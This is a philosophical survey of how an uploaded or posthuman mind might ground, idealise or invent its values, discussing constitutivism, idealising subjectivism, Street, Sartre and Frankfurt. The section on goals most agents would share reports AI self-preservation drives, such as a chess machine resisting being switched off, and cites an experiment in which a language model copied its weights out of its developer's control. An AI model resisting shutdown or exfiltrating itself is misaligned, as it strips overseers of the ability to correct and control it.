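Human beings have few ways to become anything like shmagents. They can sleep, get drunk or die, but they cannot remove one feature of their agency and keep the rest. The upload might be able to. Ferrero allowed that an agent could find life without agency attractive and deliberately turn itself into a "wanton", Harry Frankfurt's term for a creature that acts on its desires without caring which ones move it.

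If the upload considered deleting its ability to question its desires, it would still be an agent while it decided, so Silverstein could say that the norms of agency applied to the decision. If it went ahead, it would become a wanton, which on his view has no reasons at all. The possibility of redesign therefore makes Enoch's question more urgent, but does not by itself make the question harder for constitutivists to answer.

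Redesign would cause constitutivists more trouble, because it would test their accounts of agency. Silverstein claimed that a shmagent would not be much like an agent, just as a game with no board, no pieces and different rules would not be much like chess. An upload could check this by removing whatever makes it seek unity. Suppose the result still made long-term plans, weighed evidence and argued about philosophy. If self-constitution is essential to agency, this being would not be an agent, which is hard to believe. It would be more natural to conclude that self-constitution is a feature of humans and of agents that resemble them.

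Constitutivists could then look for an aim that this being also has. Ferrero distinguished the general concept of agency, which involves such things as choosing and responding to reasons, from particular conceptions of it, such as Korsgaard's. A redesigned agent might be a counterexample to a particular conception but still fit the general concept. But the more kinds of agent there can be, the less they are likely to have in common, and the harder it is to derive anything like morality from what they share. Silverstein mentions, as a separate objection from Enoch's, Kieran Setiya's earlier argument that the aim of action is too slight to yield substantive norms. An agent that could redesign itself would give constitutivists reason to worry about both objections.

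### Negarestani on the commitment to reason

Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher, gave revision a more positive role in his essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014). He drew on the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who described thinking as part of a practice of giving and asking for reasons. People who make a claim also commit themselves to what follows from it, including consequences they did not foresee. Someone who says that nobody may own a person, for example, may be committed to freeing artificial persons, even if they have never imagined one.

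Negarestani applied this idea to being human. He thought what matters about human beings is their ability to take part in this practice, and that committing oneself to being human means accepting whatever revisions reason requires, which might leave nothing of the traditional picture of the human. He called this position "inhumanism" but regarded it as a further development of humanism, not a rejection of it. On his view, the upload could give up every human reference point and still be carrying on what human beings began.

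This explains well how an agent can move beyond the human content of what it inherits, but not why agents with different commitments should converge. Carlsmith's example of the paperclip lover's reflections suggests that they might not. Negarestani could reply that reasoning is a social practice, so anyone who takes part must answer challenges from others. But an agent could answer those challenges without adopting the challengers' goals.

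Roden objected that posthumans might not take part in this practice at all. In his chapter *On Reason and Spectral Machines* (2017), he argued against Brandom's view that full agents must be social beings who use something like language. This view sets limits on how strange posthumans can be before anyone has met one. Roden thought Brandom could not explain what makes a creature's behaviour count as undertaking a commitment without appealing to how an interpreter would understand it. Since Brandom did not say what would qualify someone as an interpreter, Roden concluded that Brandom's account could not rule out stranger forms of agency.

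If Roden is right, an agent could learn, plan and maintain itself while thinking in a non-linguistic format like the one he imagined in 2011. Its thoughts might then contain no claims, so it would not have committed itself to any claim's consequences. Negarestani could decline to call such an agent rational. That would protect his account of reason, but the account would no longer apply to every posthuman agent.

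### Goals that most agents would share

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave another reason to expect very different agents to want some of the same things. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he argued that a machine with almost any goal would try to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, unless its designers prevented this. Even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off. It would also want more computing power to play better.

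Bostrom (2012) called this pattern instrumental convergence. He listed five such goals: preserving oneself, preserving one's final goals, improving one's intelligence, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Sekatskaya cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues that seems to show self-preservation in an existing system. In one setting, the language model Claude 3 Opus took an opportunity to copy its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) out of its developer's control in 35 to 80 per cent of trials. The rate was 0.5 per cent when the model had no information about new training that might change its values.

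These goals are only means. A chess player protects her queen because it helps her win, and she will sacrifice it to force checkmate. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser would protect itself as long as this led to more paperclips. If it had used up all other metal, it might turn itself into paperclips. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts the behaviour of many agents, but it does not show that agency commits them to any final value.

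Bostrom's list also overlaps with what Gewirth called freedom and well-being, since both consist of things an agent needs whatever its purpose. Gewirth hoped that agents who recognised this need in one another would respect one another's rights. Omohundro worried that the same need could lead an agent to see others as competitors for resources. The need itself does not determine which attitude an agent will take.

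In "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 blog post, the British philosopher Nick Land argued that Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes, not just means to other goals. He claimed that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating what were originally means, and that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will defeat any intelligence that spends its abilities on something else. On his view, the goal of intelligence is its own growth, and anyone who expects a superintelligence to care about paperclips has misunderstood what intelligence is.

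Even if every final value began as a means, Land's conclusion does not follow. Parental love may have evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but parents do not love their children for the sake of their genes. If an agent can come to value a means for its own sake, it can gain a new purpose that is not on Omohundro's list.

Land's argument from competition is stronger but incomplete. A paperclip maximiser would also have good reason to improve itself, and it could put off making paperclips until it had no serious rivals, so it need not fall behind an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake. In a contest that never ended, Land's agent might have the advantage, but that would only explain why its goal had spread. The upload could decide to value intelligence above everything else, but Land has not shown that it must.

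### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

Some powerful systems might not be agents in the constitutivists' sense. Sarma (2026) argued in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that no system that works entirely by optimisation can respond to norms. If so, a paperclip maximiser could be a real shmagent, and Silverstein would have to say that it has no reasons for action, so it could not be accused of ignoring them however much harm it did.

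Sarma mainly targets language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from those rankings to give each answer a single score, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that score highly.

Sarma sets two conditions for responding to norms. The system must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit can compensate for crossing them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one. An optimiser fails the first condition because it puts everything on one scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the optimiser will give it up for anything worth 101. It fails the second because it treats a violation as a low-scoring option and moves on to a better one, but never stops because continuing would be wrong.

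Sarma supports the second condition with a regress argument. If a system uses its ordinary reasoning to check whether that reasoning has broken down, a breakdown would make the check unreliable too, and a further check would have the same weakness. Sarma concludes that the system needs an alarm that interrupts it directly, as pain makes people pull a hand away from a hot stove.

The most doubtful premise is that maximising an objective determines everything that happens inside these models. Training adjusts a model to score well, but the finished model calculates which words are likely to come next, using whatever mechanisms training produced. It does not look up a score for each possible answer and choose the highest. Sekatskaya makes a similar point against critics who deny that language models think, arguing that these critics confuse the training objective with the mechanism that achieves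 it. Training by a single score could in principle produce a mechanism that always stops at a certain boundary, if models that stopped there scored better.

Sarma draws the same distinction in defence of human beings. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it did not produce people who calculate how to maximise their descendants. It gave them dispositions that work in their own way, including the ability to override an urge. If selection could do this, training presumably could too, and researchers would have to examine a model's mechanisms to find out whether it had.

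Sarma answers that a model's trained refusals are still only preferences, because people can write prompts that get around them. This is good evidence that the refusals are unreliable. But people also abandon their principles under pressure, and Sarma describes this as failing to use a capacity they still have. Sarma therefore needs evidence beyond the failures themselves that models lack this capacity.

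A machine that chose every step by maximising a number would fit Sarma's description better. Even then, many philosophers would deny that norms have to be absolute. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life has weighed one moral consideration against another, and it would be odd to say that they responded to neither. The upload is instead a copy of a human brain. Sarma's conditions apply to any system, whatever it is made of, so if the woman could respond to norms, an accurate copy of her could too.

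## Can its values be what it would endorse on ideal reflection?

Even if agency commits the upload to no particular values, the upload already has many, and an anti-realist might tell it to start from those. But people often want things that turn out badly by their own standards. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. It would be strange to say that the marriage is good for her just because she wants it. According to idealising subjectivism, what is valuable for an agent depends on what it would value after some ideal process of reflection. If the woman understood what the marriage would be like, she would probably not want it.

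### How an agent can be wrong about its own values

Carlsmith has called idealising subjectivism something like his best guess in metaethics. He defined it as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, and because, the agent would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after an idealisation procedure. The attitudes might be desires, commitments or judgements. The procedure might involve giving the agent all the relevant facts, letting it imagine them vividly, or having many copies of it debate for centuries. Something valuable relative to one agent gives that agent reasons to act, but need not give other agents reasons.

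Idealising subjectivism differs from realism in what it says makes something valuable. A realist might agree that a fully informed upload would value the relief of suffering, but would say it would do so because relieving suffering is valuable and the upload would know it. The idealising subjectivist thinks that relieving suffering is valuable relative to the upload because the idealised upload would value it.

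In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) defended a similar theory, on which something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He noted that anyone who accepts this formula still has to say, among other things, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. If "we" are human beings, the formula still defines value by reference to humans. Carlsmith's definition avoids this by making value relative to each agent.

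Both versions allow an agent to be mistaken without any value that is independent of minds. Carlsmith gave several examples:

- Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the "puppy" is a simple robot that feels nothing. If he knew this, he would stop caring about it in this way.
- Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays to swap one holiday for another and could go on paying forever. If she noticed, she would revise her preferences.
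- Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer, but wishes that she did not want this.

In each case the standard of correctness is what the same person would want under other conditions. Alfred's mistake is the simplest, because he has a settled aim and misunderstands how to achieve it. Harriet has a cruel desire and a conflicting wish to be rid of it, and an idealiser has to explain why the wish should take priority.

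Some posthuman agents might not need to idealise their values. Carlsmith imagined a paperclip-maximising robot whose programmers had written its goal in one identifiable place. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent while checking that the goal stayed the same, and anyone could find out what was valuable relative to the robot by reading the goal. Human beings have no such place, because their desires, beliefs and habits of thought are mixed together, and the upload has a copy of that mixture. An agent like this needs ideal reflection to settle what its values are, so it cannot choose a procedure for reflection by checking that the procedure leaves its values unchanged.

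In 2004 the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a design for a superintelligence that would apply this idea to humanity as a whole. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act on those wishes to the extent that they agreed. It would still use human beings as its standard, though better-informed ones than any who exist. The upload could ask what it alone would want under the same conditions.

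### Street's constructivism and the coherent Caligula

Street's Humean constructivism does not appeal to an idealised self. Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that, for Street, a fact is a reason for an agent to do something if the judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. An agent can therefore have reasons that it has overlooked. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adapts one of Street's examples, in which someone judges that she must get to Rome immediately but does not realise that she can only get there in time by plane. She has a reason to take a plane because this follows from her existing judgement.

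Philosophers illustrate an uncomfortable consequence of the theory with an "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the Roman emperor who values torturing people for fun. He has made no mistake about the facts, and none of his other values conflicts with his cruelty. Street accepts that such a person is possible and would have conclusive reason to torture people. His victims and everyone who cares about them would still have excellent reasons to stop him, but they could not truthfully tell him that he had reasoned badly.

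Few human beings could be like this. A real tyrant probably also wants trust or affection, and if he examined his values, he might see that his cruelty deprives him of them. Street thought that people have similar reasons because they share a human nature and live in similar circumstances. But this similarity is contingent, so a posthuman agent might lack it. An agent that engineers built to have consistent goals might also be far more coherent than any emperor, and so have fewer internal conflicts that could give it a reason to change.

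Agents may differ even in the standards they use to examine their values. Street extended her constructivism to reasons for belief, and Guardo imagined a thinker called Shannon who accepts whatever her evidence makes very likely, except when accepting it would make her severely depressed. Guardo thought Shannon would be peculiar but would still count as having beliefs. Street had claimed that every possible standpoint supports constructivism, because anyone can follow her Darwinian dilemma to its conclusion. But if accepting that conclusion would make Shannon severely depressed, she could reject it without breaking any rule she accepts. If there could be posthumans like Shannon, two of them could start with the same final values, examine those values faultlessly by their own standards, and still end up disagreeing.

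Dale Dorsey tried to make morality less contingent by basing it on humanity's shared evaluative nature instead of the individual's attitudes. On this view, being human gives Caligula a reason not to torture people, whatever he cares about. *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* (2025) objects that Caligula could ask why he should care about humanity's evaluations if his own attitudes give him no reason to. It proposes instead that all humans naturally share one fundamental value, a vision of goodness by which they judge actions, but acknowledges that widespread disagreement counts against this.

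The objection is harder to answer in the upload's case, since it may not be human. Dorsey's theory could perhaps use the evaluative nature of the agent's own kind instead of humanity's. That might work for a large population of posthumans who cared about similar things, although a dissenter among them could ask Caligula's question again. But the upload is the only one of its kind, so the nature of its kind is just its own nature, and the theory becomes much the same as Street's. A constructivist could also look for reasons that apply to all social beings, but the upload stopped being one when it left human society. Without humanity as a reference point, the upload has only its own attitudes and whatever follows from them.

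### Why idealise at all?

If the agent's own attitudes are the source of value, it isn't obvious why improved versions of them should have more authority than the ones it has. Enoch raised this objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel summarises. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in their watch, because the watch will then show the time more accurately. If the time *were* whatever the watch showed, they would not have this reason. Improving an agent's desires likewise makes sense if the desires are a guide to independent facts about value, but subjectivists deny that there are such facts.

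Enoch concluded that subjectivists face a dilemma. Their theory gives them a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but doing so often leads to the wrong answers. Relying on idealised desires leads to better answers, but good results alone don't justify a theory, since philosophers could design many theories to produce the same results.

An idealiser might point out that people already reflect in this way. When they are unsure about a job or a marriage, they try to imagine it more fully and trust the desires that result. Enoch thought the best explanation is that people implicitly believe in independent values and are trying to detect them. He granted that his argument does not apply to subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel observed that many prominent subjectivists propose such a revision.

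Sobel also offered a reason for idealising that does not depend on independent values. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and change the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste did not always spoil the same flavour. This is a better test because it ensures that the person is responding to what the ice cream is really like, and nobody has to believe that one flavour is objectively best to see that. Full information likewise ensures that an agent choosing between careers or ways of life is responding to what those options are really like.

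This answers Enoch's challenge well. It explains what went wrong for the woman who wanted to marry her sweetheart, since she wanted a marriage she would never have had. Sobel added that it would be odd to accuse idealisers of rigging their theory to get the answers they wanted, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

The ice cream test leaves the taster much the same, but some ways of life may be impossible to appreciate without becoming a different sort of mind. In those cases, it is less clear why the original agent should care what the new mind prefers.

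### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith illustrated this with an idealised version of himself. To have full information, he would need much more memory and many new concepts, so he imagined "galaxy Joe", a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something that no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious.

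The ordinary Joe can create either this world of patterns of light or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He leans towards the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. If galaxy Joe is the correct idealisation, he is right by definition. But perhaps the process that made him went wrong and produced something like a paperclip maximiser that began as a man. A realist could say that who is right depends on whether the patterns of light are really valuable. An idealising subjectivist needs some other way to tell an improved self from a corrupted one. The upload might face this question in practice, since it could add hardware to itself until it became something it would not now understand.

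Carlsmith found the same difficulty in a much more ordinary case. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as brainwashing, though after reading it she would think it had enlightened her. It's unclear whether her idealised self should have read it. One possible but imperfect test is to distrust any influence that could have instilled any message equally well, as hypnosis perhaps could. This seems to exclude too much, since people come to love whichever town they grow up in, and that does not seem to be a corruption. The test might also miss a dangerous idea that works only because of what it says.

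Full information may help less than it seems to. Idealising subjectivists usually agree with David Hume that facts alone cannot determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If that is true of the few facts people know, it should be true of all the facts together, so galaxy Joe would still have to decide how to resolve his conflicts. Carlsmith also asked if someone deciding whether to euthanise their dog should consult a galaxy-sized mind that had developed from the dog. Most people would find this absurd, and he wondered what makes the human case different.

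The agent's own attitudes might determine which procedure is ideal, but then it matters whether these are its present attitudes or its idealised ones. Its present attitudes may conflict about procedures, and relying on them also protects them from criticism. Suppose the upload trusted a method of reflection, and then learned that the method would eliminate its concern for the dead woman's descendants. It might reasonably take this as evidence against the method.

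Using idealised attitudes to choose the procedure is circular, because the upload needs to know which procedure is ideal before it can find out what its idealised self would choose. Carlsmith compared this to telling a group that cannot agree on how to vote to use the best voting procedure. The upload could instead accept a procedure if the self it produces would approve of it, but that test is too easy to pass. Someone who brainwashed the upload into maximising paperclips could also make it grateful for the brainwashing. Adding supervisors does not help either. If ten copies of the upload spend a thousand years checking every step, a hundred copies could spend a million years checking those ten, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

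### When the order of reflection changes the result

A procedure may also have no single result, because the order of its steps can change the outcome. Suppose the upload values solitude at 0.6 and company at 0.4, and the two conflict. Step A of its reflection drops the weaker of two conflicting values. Step B provides a vivid experience of company, which adds 0.3 to the value of company if the upload still values company at all. If A comes first, the upload ends up valuing only solitude, but if B comes first, company rises to 0.7 and A then drops solitude.

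| Order | At the start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Solitude 0.6, company 0.4 | Solitude 0.6 | Solitude 0.6 |
| B, then A | Solitude 0.6, company 0.4 | Solitude 0.6, company 0.7 | Company 0.7 |

If the upload begins with A, it gives up company, and the later experience has no effect. If it begins with B, it comes to value company more than solitude and gives up solitude instead. Both orders apply the same steps to the same agent, and both results are coherent.

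Sobel's ice cream test supports learning about options before discarding any, since nobody would rule out a flavour before tasting it. That would put B first, but B gives the upload a vivid experience only of company. Suppose a step C did the same for solitude and added 0.3 to it. If both experiences came before A, solitude would have 0.9 and company 0.7, so the upload would give up company after all. The rule "learn first" therefore settles the order only if we can also say which experiences the upload should have, and whether the extra 0.3 reflects an insight or something more like an addiction.

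The upload could let its present values choose the order. Since it currently prefers solitude, it might prefer to start with A, but that preference would then influence the reflection meant to test it. The upload also can't choose by asking which result it would endorse afterwards, because it would be glad of the order it had followed whether it started with A and became solitary or started with B and became sociable.

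Street's view suggests that the more deeply held value should take priority. Street considered someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to live a long and healthy life, but who is allergic to the nuts in the chili. The person's judgement about health takes priority because it and many of her other judgements support each other. If solitude is similarly bound up with the upload's long projects, that is a reason to keep it whichever step comes first. Still, a vivid experience of company might give the upload new projects that involve other people, and it would then matter whether the upload measured the depth of its values before or after the experience.

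Depth also cannot settle a conflict between two equally shallow judgements. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges both that she ought to choose soup over salad and that she ought to choose salad over soup. On Street's view, these judgements conflict so directly that neither is genuine. She then seems to have no reason to choose either dish, which is implausible if both are tasty and nutritious.

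The upload might do better to question step A. Carlsmith asked why consistency should eliminate other values when an agent could treat it as one value among many. Without step A, the upload would end up valuing solitude at 0.6 and company at 0.7, and the order would no longer matter. It could spend some decades alone and others in company. This is probably the best solution when an agent can divide its time, but it doesn't help with a choice such as whether to permanently delete the capacity for loneliness. In such cases, an idealiser can hope that longer reflection would lead to the same answer from every starting point, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

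### Reflection and self-creation

Even if reflection did have a single result, Carlsmith thought that an agent could be too passive in following it. Suppose the upload believes that it should do whatever it would do with full information, and then it gets full information. Now it should do whatever it would do in its current situation. But in this situation it would try to do what it should, so it still has no answer. Galaxy Joe would have the same problem, since he has no wiser self to consult. Carlsmith allowed that some versions of the theory escape this loop by appealing to desires, which can arise without the agent choosing them. If the desires conflict, however, the agent may still have to decide between them.

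Carlsmith concluded that reflection cannot replace self-creation. An agent has to decide which books, experiences and future selves to trust. These decisions partly make the agent who it is, so they cannot all be attempts to copy a self that already exists in outline. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject this self even if every idealisation procedure led to it, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it.

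This is reassuring, but it makes the source of the friend's values less clear. If he rejects Voldemort because he cares about other people now, his present values have authority over his idealised ones, and Enoch would ask why he needed the idealised ones. If he rejects Voldemort without relying on any value, he seems to be making a radical choice, and it is doubtful that anyone can. Carlsmith admitted that he had not worked out how creative choices differ from arbitrary ones. He did point out that someone who picks between two identical objects remains indifferent between them, while someone who chooses what kind of person to be does not.

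An idealiser can still identify some mistakes and some reasons to act. Alfred is making a mistake about his robot puppy, and we don't need a theory of ideal reflection to show it. There may also be things that hardly any plausible idealised version of an agent would want. Carlsmith thought it would be a mistake for him to devote his life to eating bricks or torturing cats, because none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would care for either, however much they disagreed about galaxy Joe's patterns of light. If the solitary upload and the sociable one would both want to keep the promise about the letters, the present upload has some reason to keep it, even without knowing which of them it will become.

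For everything else, the upload can treat its idealised selves as advisers. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a "ghost" version of himself that can go anywhere, has unlimited patience and sees other people's lives vividly, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost more than he would trust a galaxy-sized brain, because he can understand the ghost.

How far the upload should defer to such advisers depends partly on how settled its values already are. An upload that already cares deeply about something could lose that value by deferring. This counts against the argument that it should always defer because it will find the right answer if all procedures agree and lose nothing if they don't. The upload could instead send a copy of itself to live among other people for ten years and listen carefully to its report, without promising to want whatever the copy had come to want.

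## Can an agent choose its values from nothing?

If the upload treats its idealised selves as advisers, it still has to decide which one to trust. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people who choose an adviser have already committed themselves. In occupied France, someone who wanted a priest's advice could go to one who supported the resistance, one who collaborated with the Germans, or one who was waiting to see how things went, and would know roughly what each would say. Sartre concluded that people can't get their values from outside themselves and have to invent them.

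### Sartre's student

Sartre contrasted human beings with a paper-knife, which has a purpose before it exists because its maker has one in mind. As an atheist, he held that no God had designed human beings, and he inferred that no human nature determines how they should live. By "existence comes before essence," he meant that people first exist and then define themselves through what they do.

A mind that engineers built for some task looks more like the paper-knife. But Sartre added that his view would hold even if God existed, because people would still have to decide what to make of themselves. By the same reasoning, an artificial mind that had read all of its makers' plans would still have to decide whether to follow them.

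Sartre's main example is a student who came to him for advice during the war. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French forces in England. But his mother lived only for him, and she would despair if he left. He could be certain of helping her by staying, whereas if he set out for England he might end up in a Spanish camp or filling in forms in an office.

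Sartre argued that no moral doctrine could settle whether the student should stay with his mother or join the fighters. Christians should love their neighbour, but the student could not tell whether he owed more to his mother or to his fellow fighters. Kant's rule against using people as a means did not help, since whichever side he neglected would become a means to the other. The student decided to follow his stronger feeling. Sartre thought this was circular, because the student could find out whether he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

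The point about feelings is overstated. A son who has looked after his mother for years has some evidence of how much he loves her. But he could not use that evidence to decide whether love should outweigh the war, which was the harder part of his problem.

Sartre denied that such choices are capricious. The student could not avoid choosing, since doing nothing meant staying at home. Sartre also compared him to a painter, who follows no rule about what to paint but whose finished work people can still judge. And he thought that anyone who sees that values depend on them can consistently will only freedom, including the freedom of others, as the foundation of those values. He therefore counted two opposed moralities as equivalent. Maggie Tulliver, in George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss*, gives up the man she loves out of loyalty to other people, while a heroine of Stendhal's would have sacrificed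 the other woman to her passion. Sartre thought both acted in the name of freedom.

### Nietzsche's creators

Friedrich Nietzsche called for creating new values some sixty years earlier, but his creators do not start from nothing. In a parable in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), the spirit is first a camel that carries the weight of the old values, then a lion that rejects them, and only then a child that can create. In *The Gay Science* (1882), Nietzsche praised people who "give style" to their character. They survey the strengths and weaknesses of their nature and fit them into an artistic plan through long practice, removing some traits and finding new uses for others.

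Nietzsche thought that people's values express their drives, which have a history and compete with one another. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he ridiculed the idea that a person could be their own cause, comparing it to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. On his account, the upload would have to make its new values out of the dead woman's drives, and a mind built from scratch would have to use whatever its training had given it. He also judged values by whether they expressed strength and affirmed life, a standard that his creators of values did not invent.

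### Taylor's objection

Charles Taylor argued against Sartre in "Responsibility for Self" (reprinted in Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*). Taylor called a choice "radical" if it has no reasons behind it. He agreed that Sartre's student faced a terrible dilemma, but argued that it was a dilemma only because his mother's need and his country's need already had a claim on him. If the student had created both claims by choosing them, he could have ended the dilemma by cancelling one. He could also have chosen to make going out for an ice cream an agonising dilemma.

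Taylor then replaced the war in the example with a holiday, so that the son can either stay with his sick mother or go to the Riviera. He obviously ought to stay. If this obligation came from a radical choice, then before he chose, staying would not yet be his duty and going would not yet be selfish. If he became more and more convinced that he owed it to her to stay, he would be recognising an obligation, not creating one. If he did whatever attracted him more, he would be following a preference and calling it a duty. And if he ignored everything that drew him either way, it is hard to see why what he did should count as a choice.

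Taylor concluded that people can make a radical choice between two things they already judge to be worthy, but that such a choice cannot create the judgement of worth. He also noticed that existentialists admire people who face their freedom honestly and look down on those who hide from it. Sartre said in a lecture that he was only pointing out an error when he accused someone of self-deception, but later in the lecture he made an openly moral judgement, calling people who hide from their freedom cowards. Honesty about freedom therefore seems to be a value he did not regard as optional.

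In *Existentialist Voluntarism as a Source of Normativity*, Cohen (2008) replied that Taylor begs the question by assuming that a self with settled concerns exists before the choice, whereas for Sartre there is at first only an ability to choose. Cohen allowed, however, that people rarely make radical choices and that most of life rests on ends they did not adopt in this way. He said the student did not choose his two ends but could choose to reject one. This makes radical choice more plausible but concedes Taylor's main point, because the choice no longer creates the claims it decides between.

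### Picking and choosing

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished two ways of selecting. People choose when they have a reason to prefer one option to the others, and pick when they want one of the options but are indifferent between them. A shopper facing a shelf of identical soup cans has a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one, so it is rational to pick. Picking can also be rational when the options differ. Someone who must open one of two closed doors may have to pick even if much depends on it, and a traveller may pick a hotel because comparing them all would take too long.

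Cohen quotes their suggestion that "there can only be picking" among the ultimate alternatives in life. If so, Sartre's student and the shopper are doing much the same thing. In *Opting* (1985), Ullmann-Margalit later treated decisions that transform the person who makes them as a separate category. She held that standard decision theory mainly suits medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very large ones each need their own treatment.

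A shopper who picks one can of soup over another is serving a desire for soup that she already has, but a final value doesn't serve a prior desire in this way. The shopper also stays indifferent between the cans after picking, so she would lose nothing if someone swapped hers for the next one. An agent that is equally indifferent between relieving suffering and making paperclips doesn't yet value either, and picking one would not by itself make the agent value it.

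Cohen thought that a groundless choice still has some value for the agent because it comes from the agent's own will. He just laughs when he puts on odd socks by accident, but he cares how his deliberate actions turn out. This is true, but it doesn't show that choosing something makes it better than the alternatives. A traveller who tosses a coin to choose between two trains may be glad to have settled the matter without thinking that the one he takes is any better.

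Cohen also made the more ambitious claim that people can sometimes distance themselves from all their ends at once and still choose. He wanted this to be possible because he doubted that people can become impartial by checking some of their ends against others, which he compared to cleaning one dirty sponge with another. A desire for self-aggrandisement, for example, might influence so many of a person's ends that they would have no clean one to start from. He expected agents who had stepped back from all their ends to choose rationality and reach the same moral judgements, since nothing would distinguish one agent from another.

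That expectation seems unfounded. Two fair coins can land differently even if they don't differ in any relevant way. If nothing inclines an agent towards rationality, nothing makes it likely to choose rationality. As Cohen recognised, wanting impartiality is a reason to hope that complete detachment is possible, but not evidence that it is.

### The regress

Suppose engineers offer the upload three complete value systems and promise to install whichever it selects. The first is devoted to relieving suffering, the second to discovering mathematical truths, and the third to making paperclips. The upload needs a standard to rank them. The first system will probably win if the standard is how much suffering each would relieve, and the second if it is how many theorems each would prove. Averaging the results would assume that each standard deserves equal weight. If the upload drew lots, it would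 still have to decide each system's chance of being chosen.

An upload that uses a standard to choose its values from a menu either already holds that standard, in which case it is not choosing from nothing, or picked the standard, in which case that earlier choice was arbitrary. The upload could delete all its values before opening the menu, but it would then have no reason to finish reading the options. Harry Frankfurt argued, in a passage that Cohen disputes, that people without any fixed ends could not deliberate conscientiously and that their choices would be entirely arbitrary.

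In "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson set out a regress of this kind, which he called the Basic Argument. It concerns ultimate responsibility, the sort that could make it just to reward people in heaven or punish them in hell. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts as it does because of the way it is, including what it values.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what it does, it must therefore be ultimately responsible for the way it is, at least in the relevant mental respects.
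3. To be responsible for the way it is, it must have consciously chosen to be that way and brought this about.
4. It can make a reasoned choice of this kind only if it already has some principles of choice, such as preferences, values or ideals.
5. To be ultimately responsible for that choice, it must be ultimately responsible for having those principles.
6. It must therefore have chosen those principles too, using earlier ones, and so on without end.
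7. No agent can complete an infinite series of choices, so no agent is ultimately responsible for what it does.

The argument doesn't depend on determinism. If chance had played a part in forming the agent's first principles, the agent would be no more responsible for them.

Human beings rarely meet the condition in step 3, since they have little control over their own characters. The upload could meet it easily by rewriting whatever it liked. But it would have to make its first change using the values it got from the woman, and its second using the values that resulted from the first. After a thousand changes, its values might look nothing like hers, but the series would still begin with a scan it did not choose.

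Strawson's argument is about responsibility, so even if it succeeds, an inherited value can still be justified. Choosing from a menu of value systems raises a separate problem about justification. If the upload merely picked the standard it uses to compare the systems, that standard gives it no reason to think the winning system is better than the others. Someone who believes in self-created values must answer both problems.

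### Frankfurt on what an agent cannot help caring about

Frankfurt at first argued that a desire is a person's own when the person wants it to move them to act, which he called a second-order volition. Watson objected that a higher-order desire is just another desire, with no special authority unless the person identifies with it too. Watson also thought that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly.

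Frankfurt made caring central in "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982) and later work. People cannot help caring about some things, and he called the resulting limits on what they can bring themselves to do "volitional necessity". One of his examples is a mother who decides it would be best to give up her child for adoption, then finds she cannot go through with it. Unlike an addict who wishes he could quit, she endorses the love that stops her and doesn't want the power to overcome it.

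Frankfurt accepted that a reasoned choice depends on something the agent already has, and that nobody chooses all of it, but he denied that a value has to be chosen to be one's own. His view does not refute Strawson's argument about ultimate responsibility, but it makes ultimate responsibility seem less important. It does not solve the problem of justification, because someone like Street's coherent Caligula could wholeheartedly endorse his love of torture.

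Frankfurt could argue that an agent able to delete any of its concerns can still have things it cannot help caring about. The mother was physically able to hand over her child but could not bring herself to do it. Similarly, the upload might have the tools to delete its concern for the woman's descendants but be unable to bring itself to use them. This inability protects the concern only against changes the upload finds unthinkable. If it found a reduction of 1 per cent a year acceptable, only about 13 per cent of the concern would be left after two centuries.

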